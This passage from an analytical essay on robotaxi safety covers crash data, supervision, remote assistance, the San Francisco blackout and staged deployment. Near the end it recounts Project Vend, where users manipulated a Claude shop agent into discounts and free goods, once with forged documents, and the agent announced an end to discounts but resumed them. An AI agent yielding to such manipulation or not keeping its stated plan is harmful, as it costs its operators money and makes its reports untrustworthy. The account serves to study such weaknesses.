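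The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers and might replace them. This makes the benchmark fair for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes now, but it doesn't show that they drive as well as an attentive person. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a somewhat harder comparison, against people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than these drivers.

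A New York report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of professional ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one crash makes up a third of the evidence. In that crash, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, and one of those cars bumped a Waymo. If the report's figure is based on three crashes, chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.4. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is also based on three crashes, but 58 were expected, so chance can't explain the gap.

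About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries but little of the equally large reduction in airbag deployments.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The calculation in the last section required about 275 million miles without a death, and Waymos have already been in fatal crashes. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, so an average driver would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal Waymo crashes in the period that this mileage covers, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a third afterwards in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. A fleet that averaged six would have two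 or fewer about 6% of the time, so the result suggests that Waymo's rate may be lower but just misses the usual 5% standard. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because they are so rare.

A rate per mile also doesn't measure how many miles will be driven. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that robotaxis may draw people away from public transport, which is safer than any car, and points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That rise is only 0.4%, and city totals couldn't show Waymo's effect, because from 2021 to 2024 people in the areas where it operated drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that a Waymo drove.

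The argument about extra driving is stronger than the one about injury totals. Waymo's reply that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes doesn't follow from its figures. If a Waymo has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as a person, 100 Waymo miles prevent injuries only if they replace more than 18 miles of human driving. A trip that replaces a drive in someone's own car easily meets that condition, but one that replaces a train journey adds a small risk, even if the car drives very well.

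### Why so many people drive into Waymos

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymos probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
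| Someone ran into a moving Waymo, but not from behind | 12 |
| Other vehicles collided without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In most of these crashes another driver made a serious mistake. But 48 of the 78 were rear-end collisions, which could also mean that Waymos stop when people don't expect them to. The high share doesn't settle this, because a car that avoids most other kinds of crash will have a high share of rear-end collisions anyway. It is more useful to compare how often cars are hit from behind per mile.

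Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against 169 expected from human drivers. In a two-car rear-end crash, one car hits the other, so the human driver would be the one hit in about half of the 169. Waymos very rarely run into the car ahead. That alone would cut their total to about 85, close to the actual 88, even if other drivers hit them as often as they hit anyone else.

Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. The estimate is based on only 13 such crashes, so the interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.35 to 1.03. So Waymos are probably not hit from behind much more often than an average car, and may be hit less often.

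An average can still hide a problem with particular stops. In 24 of the 48 collisions, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a traffic light, where drivers behind should expect a stationary car. Another 13 happened while the Waymo was moving and six while it was giving way. In one case, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped because it detected a potential emergency vehicle nearby. There may not have been one. The driver behind should have kept a safe distance, but a needless stop makes a crash more likely when someone doesn't. Testing this would require comparing how often Waymos and people brake without a visible reason, and how often someone hits them when they do.

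When a Waymo car did make a mistake, it was usually by being too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not yet cleared for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but after two minutes and 18 seconds an SUV swung round it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

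Both human error and the Waymo's behaviour contributed to that crash. The SUV driver changed lanes into another vehicle, but wouldn't have needed to change lanes if the Waymo had not stopped there. The crash can't appear in Waymo's comparison because it happened on a motorway and nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves out such crashes because police data on human drivers don't include them either. This keeps the comparison even, but a car that causes other vehicles to crash by stopping in the wrong place will look safer than it is.

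Legal rules don't fully settle where a car may stop. In San Francisco, another vehicle hit a Waymo that was stopped in a "no stopping" zone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Understanding AI that one can ask whether the stop was lawful or whether a taxi would have stopped there. Other drivers are used to taxis, so they can expect some stops that break the law.

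### Blocked ambulances and near misses

A robotaxi can do harm without crashing. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) describes a 2026 CNN investigation of such cases, which used government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. CNN documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into construction zones and flooded streets. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

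CNN also examined about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported since January 2025. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary, Waymo was not to blame for most of them, and none of the crashes for which it seemed responsible caused a serious injury. CNN's findings therefore support the crash statistics, but also include information that the statistics leave out.

Emergency crews have complained about driverless cars for years. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes San Francisco fire department memos that record at least 68 incidents with Waymo and Cruise cars. Some of the cars blocked narrow roads and forced fire engines to take detours. The Frisc reports that one blocked fire truck lost four minutes. In another case, a Cruise car drove into a crash scene, the police officer guiding a fire truck had to jump aside, and the truck hit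 a parked car.

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. City leaders told CNN that Waymos had obstructed the response, but according to a statement in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), the problem was resolved quickly and did not significantly affect patient care. OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) reports that by July, NHTSA had documented several cases of driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire trucks or entering emergency scenes, and had demanded urgent fixes.

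Waymo told CNN that these incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but there is no comparable figure for human drivers. Drivers don't report their own near misses, and passers-by are more likely to film a robotaxi than an ordinary car. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed to advance, and it would not have produced figures for human drivers.

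Few of these failures come from human unpredictability. Handling a flooded street doesn't require predicting people. Firefighters follow procedures, so a driver who sees hoses across a street has a good idea what the crew will do next. The car has to recognise the scene and obey an officer's gesture over a green light.

### Uber, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

Separating four things that can go wrong makes serious cases easier to understand. Perception is detecting something and recognising what it is. Prediction is estimating where it will go. Rules are the designers' decisions about what the car should do in general, such as how fast to drive past a school. Response is what the car does once it has detected danger or hit something.

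On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, and hard braking could have stopped it in under 30 metres.

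The software could label something as a pedestrian only if it was near a crossing, and Herzberg was not. It switched several times between labelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, and never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

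The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid doing so for false alarms. The engineers relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the harm.

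Crossing a road away from a crossing is illegal in some places but very common, so it would be wrong to blame this death on unpredictable human behaviour. The failure began in perception, because the designers had given the software no way to recognise such a pedestrian. The wrong labels then led to wrong predictions, and the programmed pause used up most of the time left to respond.

### Cruise, 2023: what to do after a collision

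The accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was much harder to foresee. A human driver hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but stopped on top of her. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Few drivers would have predicted that a person would land in front of them, and the worst failure came after the car had stopped. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the contact for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic would have been reasonable after a side impact, but here it meant driving with a person underneath. The car's response didn't allow for the possibility that it had misread the collision. The reviewers thought that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and not driven on.

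A rule that the car must stay still after touching a person would have prevented the Cruise dragging, but it can also do harm. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked hard from 35 mph but rolled onto his foot at 4 mph and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites a report to NHTSA that describes moderate injuries. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their cars more reluctant to move because of the Cruise case. A person would have looked under the car before deciding whether to move it, and a driverless car needs some way to do the same.

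Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Neither crash would have changed a crash rate much, which is one reason to study individual cases alongside the statistics.

### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind an SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact. The child stood up and walked to the pavement, and NHTSA confirmed that the injuries were minor.

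Waymo says that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the difference matters, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the claim comes from the company's own reconstruction, and the comparison covers only how quickly the driver reacts once the child appears. A careful person who saw children arriving at a school might already have been driving more slowly.

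By a rough calculation, a car that began braking equally hard at the same point would have stopped short of the child from any speed below about 15.9 mph. The limit in the nearby school zone was 15 mph. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, and here it fell by 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². The calculation assumes that the child would have stepped out at the same distance from the slower car.

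Accounts differ on whether that limit applied where the crash happened. Teoh and colleagues, citing the Safety Board, place the crash in a school zone. Understanding AI places it in a 25 mph area 40 feet north of the zone. If that is right, the Waymo was well within the speed limit, but a child is no less likely to run into the road 40 feet outside a school zone.

NHTSA and the Safety Board both opened investigations. Teoh and colleagues mentioned the Safety Board's inquiry in July 2026 but cited no findings. Based on the facts Waymo has given, the car responded quickly, and none of its sensors could have seen through the SUV. The software could not predict the path of a child it had not detected, but it could have taken account of the school, the hour and the parked cars, and slowed down in case a child was there. The main question about the car's driving is therefore whether its rules should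 have made it approach more slowly than 17 mph.

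## Using people as supervisors and as a fallback

Uber's test car had a safety driver to catch what the software missed, but she was looking towards her phone. Companies add a human helper because a person may cope with situations nobody planned for. But the system's results then depend on the helper's actions too, and helpers get distracted, misread situations, and trust the machine too much or too little.

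Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 situations and a supervisor catches half of these, which removes 0.5 mistakes per 1,000. If the supervisor also turns one good decision in 1,000 into a bad one, that adds about 1, and the pair does worse than the software alone. In general, a supervisor who can overrule the software helps only if

f × c > (1 − f) × e

where f is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and e is the share of its good decisions that the supervisor spoils. Better software makes this condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more good decisions to spoil.

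### Three jobs for a human helper

| Role | What the person must notice | Time available | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor | Any mistake, often without an alarm | Sometimes a second or two | Stops paying attention |
| Person who takes over on request | The alert, then the traffic around the car | Whatever warning the system gives | Responds late, or responds quickly but badly |
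| Remote assistant | What the car is unsure about, from its cameras and other data | As long as the car can safely wait | Answers wrongly, late or not at all |

People who must monitor a system continuously have the hardest job. In a car with partial automation, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take control. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day will face one about every 333 days. On all the other days, looking away does no harm, so the driver comes to believe that it is safe.

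Improving the software can make this worse. If the software makes a mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers miss 10% of them, one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. Suppose an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but drivers then relax so much that they miss half of them. One now goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles, so the car is only twice as safe.

### How quickly drivers take over

With more capable automation, the driver may look away but must take over on request. Researchers measure the time between the request and the driver's response, mostly in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, found that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 82 metres in the average time and almost 600 metres in the longest. The review also cites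 data from four vehicle manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, with mean times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. According to the review, times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

How quickly a driver takes over from an automated car depends heavily on what they are doing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers responded faster when they weren't holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but few owners will have had that practice. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers also responded faster in urgent situations, so when a takeover is slow, part of the delay may be the driver choosing to finish a message first.

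An earlier warning helps, although drivers use up some of the extra time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites analyses in which drivers took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. Five more seconds of warning would therefore leave the average driver another 3.5 to 4 seconds to look around and decide what to do. But the car can give an earlier warning only if it recognises the problem early enough, which it can do for the end of a mapped motorway but not for a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

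The averages also make takeovers look safer than they are. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that individual drivers can take far longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. If one driver in 100 needs more than ten seconds, and a fleet makes 10,000 takeover requests a day with ten seconds' warning, 100 drivers a day will respond too late. Martens and Zhang add that their analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds but swerves into the next lane counts as fast. Participants also know they are in an experiment, so they may expect something to happen.

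### What remote assistants do

A driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. When it is unclear how to proceed, the car contacts a remote team for advice but keeps control of the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Someone on the team might confirm that a lane is closed, for example, and the car then plans a way round it.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies about their remote assistance and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None would disclose how often its cars need help. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its US assistants and 250 for those overseas. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving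 dangerous. No research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance, where such a delay should matter less because the car still steers and brakes itself.

The quality of the assistant's answer is a bigger concern. An assistant joins in the middle of a situation and sees only what the car sends. All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors show, but it is much less able to reject advice about whatever it was unsure of when it requested help.

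### Whether a person improves the decision

Experiments outside driving have compared people and AI systems working together with each working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so zero means no difference.

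| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

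AI usually helped the person, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect size of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better one alone. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

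Two tasks from one experiment show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better alone. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people working with it saw its answer before giving their own. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They judged whether hotel reviews were fake correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI did by itself. If the person and the AI had erred independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews. The correct answer was usually available, but people often couldn't tell whose it was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

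In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. They found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (+0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is an association, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed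 in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

The medical study by Bean and colleagues is an extreme example, since the models named a relevant condition far more often on their own than people did with the models' help. Those people were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence of how well a doctor would do with the same model.

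For driverless cars, these results favour asking people specific questions over having them check every decision. But in the experiments, each person had a task and an AI ready to help with it, while a remote assistant serves many cars, which may all need help at once.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants equals the rate at which questions arrive multiplied by the time it takes to answer each one. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the answers take 30,000 seconds of work per hour. Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives an average of about 8.3 busy assistants.

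The company needs a few more than that because questions come in clusters. If they arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing formulas assume, cars would wait 34 seconds on average with nine assistants and under two seconds with twelve. A small reserve is therefore enough on an ordinary day.

Now suppose something happens across the city that makes every car ask for help every two minutes. The work rises thirtyfold, and the company needs 250 assistants to keep up. If it has 70, they can answer 140 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only about every seven minutes and spends five of those minutes waiting for it. At any moment, about 720 cars are waiting for an answer. Some may be blocking a junction, which delays other cars and gives them reasons to ask for help too.

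Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the Chinese company WeRide reported 40 cars per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its competitor Pony AI has 20. Investors like more cars per operator because it lowers costs. If each question takes 30 seconds, Waymo's assistants could answer an average of 2.8 questions per car per hour by working constantly. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how close it normally comes to that limit.

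### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could do this by themselves, but sometimes they sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to go, and stayed stopped until someone answered. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment out of "an abundance of caution" (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025).

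Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

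By then the cars were already in the way of emergency crews. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and cars got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation.

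Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymos entered the area, and some stopped more than once, although the Transportation Authority describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion as well as cars stopped at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two cars. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way.

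The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could mostly handle them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the staffing and the slow decision to stop service. But the cars were designed to wait for an answer, so a shortage of assistants left them blocking junctions.

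The shortage was worse because the cars behaved alike. Human drivers at dark signals would each decide for themselves, sometimes badly, rather than all wait for the same 70 people. A commentary by Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have to free them in a particular order. An assistant who deals with one car at a time can easily miss this.

### What Waymo changed

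Waymo now has an alert that goes off when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region don't need to contact an assistant at a dark signal. One decision by a person can replace thousands of separate answers, which removes the surge from the load calculation without adding assistants.

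The change also removes a safety check. Whether that matters depends on how often assistants told cars not to go. If they almost always approved, asking them mostly caused delay, but if they regularly stopped cars from pulling out in front of someone, the cars need another way to avoid that. Waymo has not published this figure in its accounts of the blackout. At the hearing, it also declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of assistants to cars, or when it would have the capacity to answer faster.

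Waymo said it had also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and begun to sort problems by priority. In May 2026 the state commission's staff asked the company to explain how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved its updated passenger safety plan that August, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's public transport agency had objected that Waymos might block its buses and trolleys in a similar outage. The commission's staff replied that road safety is the responsibility of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

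Special treatment for dark signals doesn't help with other problems that affect many cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). That November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Neither account attributes the problems to a shortage of assistants, but in both incidents many cars needed help at once.

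### When no answer comes

A human fallback reduces risk when the person can contribute something the system lacks and has time to do so. Someone who watches continuously is most useful in early testing, when the software still makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert. A driver who takes over on request can help when the car can detect well in advance that it is approaching a situation it can't handle. A remote assistant can help a car that can wait safely, such as one parked outside a closed street. None of them can respond reliably to emergencies that unfold in a second or two, so the car has to handle those itself.

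The car also needs a safe action to take when nobody responds. Several companies told the senator's office that a car which can't reach an assistant in time typically pulls over. This works only if there is room and the car can do so without advice. Stopping in the lane may be the worst choice, as the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge showed.

A designer can reduce this danger by having the car request help earlier. If it does so 100 metres before a junction where the traffic lights are out, it can still turn off or park while it waits, instead of holding up everyone behind it at the stop line. The request should also have a time limit, after which the car uses a fallback that the designer has tested. For example, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and go in its turn if the way is clearly free, and otherwise leave by another street.

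Waymo needs a similar rule for the whole fleet. On 20 December, it suspended service almost an hour after the surge in questions. The company said it did not cancel trips in progress because it wanted to get riders to their destinations. It could still have stopped accepting new trips in the affected area as soon as waiting times passed a fixed limit, which would have kept more cars from joining the queue.

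Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove that their cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would have helped in December, when the cars could still contact remote staff. An earthquake might bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, and every car would then have to get out of the way without remote help.

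## Releasing in stages and tracking how people adapt

A company cannot rehearse an earthquake on public streets, and its system will also fail in a city in ways that nobody thought to test. The company can limit the harm by starting with a narrow operating domain, meaning the places, times and conditions in which the system may run, and widening it as the evidence improves. It also has to watch what happens and be ready to narrow the domain again.

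California issues permits for self-driving cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then carries the public. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold a permit for the first stage, six have received one for the second, and three have received one to deploy without a human driver. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing.

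A deployment permit covers only the operating domain that the company describes in its application. To widen that domain, Waymo needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which assesses whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk on the road. It then needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews how the company protects passengers.

| Area added to Waymo's paid driverless service | DMV approval | Commission approval |
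|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | before December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 2025 | August 2026 |

"Unreasonable risk" is a judgement, so a company also needs to write down its own conditions for expanding and pausing service before anything goes wrong. It might open the next district after two million miles with no more than three blocked junctions, and stop accepting trips in any district that has two blocked junctions in a day. If it waits for an incident to set these limits, it will have to choose them while passengers are waiting and revenue is at stake.

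A deployment can be narrowed temporarily and in one area. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules let local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and stay out of until the incident is over.

### Why a good test result goes out of date

Evidence gathered before release shows how people behave when they are not yet used to the system. Suppose someone steps out in front of a test car once every 100 miles, and the car hits one in a million of them, or one person per 100 million miles. If people come to expect the car to stop and step out ten times as often, it will hit one person per 10 million miles, even though the software hasn't changed.

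Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) explains why people might be more willing to step in front of driverless cars. It treats a crossing without traffic lights as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first but would rather give way than collide. Pedestrians often wait even where the law gives them priority, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. A driverless car that obeys the law and avoids risk removes most of that doubt, so the pedestrian's best move is to walk.

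The rule for when a merging car should go ahead also applies to a pedestrian crossing the road. Suppose being hit is 100,000 times as bad as a short wait. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the car would fail to stop less than about once in 100,000 times. If human drivers fail once in 10,000 times and driverless cars once in a million, a pedestrian following this rule would wait for human drivers but walk in front of driverless cars.

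Millard-Ball thought this could make city streets much better for people on foot. It could also make driverless cars so slow that passengers prefer to drive themselves, or lead cities to put up fences and punish jaywalking. His argument assumes that pedestrians can recognise a driverless car, which is easy with a Waymo because of the sensors on its roof. The argument is weaker while most traffic has human drivers, because anyone who steps out without looking will probably step in front of a human driver. Waymo's more assertive driving style also reduces the pedestrian's advantage.

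### What people have done so far

People don't seem to exploit a driverless car much the first time they meet one. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty, and observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a roundabout. The encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to step out. But Millard-Ball's prediction depends on people learning how the car behaves, and these people had no time to do so.

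Drivers may adapt sooner. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in which 18 drivers met cars that either looked automated or didn't. The drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of the cars that looked automated. The sample is small, but the effect is in the direction Millard-Ball predicted.

In 2023, activists in San Francisco set out to exploit driverless cars. They showed that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a car, and encouraged others to try it. Like the attacks on Go programs, the trick worked on every copy of the policy.

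Overtrust is easier to measure among people inside a car, because researchers can film them for weeks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Ten of their volunteers drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane but needed constant supervision. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. A one-day trial would have missed this change.

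### A shop whose customers learned to ask for discounts

A chatbot's users can experiment more freely than pedestrians, because they lose nothing if an attempt fails. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, a trial it describes in *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the staff's messaging system. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work.

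Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and some then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave away other items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

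Discounts were only part of the problem, since Claudius also sold goods below cost unprompted. But the haggling was predictable, because staff wanted low prices and kept asking. A simulated customer who makes one polite request and accepts the answer would not have exposed the weakness.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better records of what its stock had cost. It made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. The shop mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to these procedures. Anthropic also added a second agent as manager, which was less useful. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds and store credits rose. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the manager probably had the same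 weakness it was meant to correct.

The Wall Street Journal then tried a version of the shop in its newsroom. Journalists persuaded the agent running it to make everything free and used forged company documents to overrule the manager, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars. An improvement measured with one group of customers had not carried over to a group that tried harder to exploit the shop. When a company releases an agent in stages, each new group of users therefore widens the operating domain, even if the software and the task stay the same.

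### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus stops signalling. Children behave unpredictably around a bus, but the bus itself signals about as clearly as any road user can.

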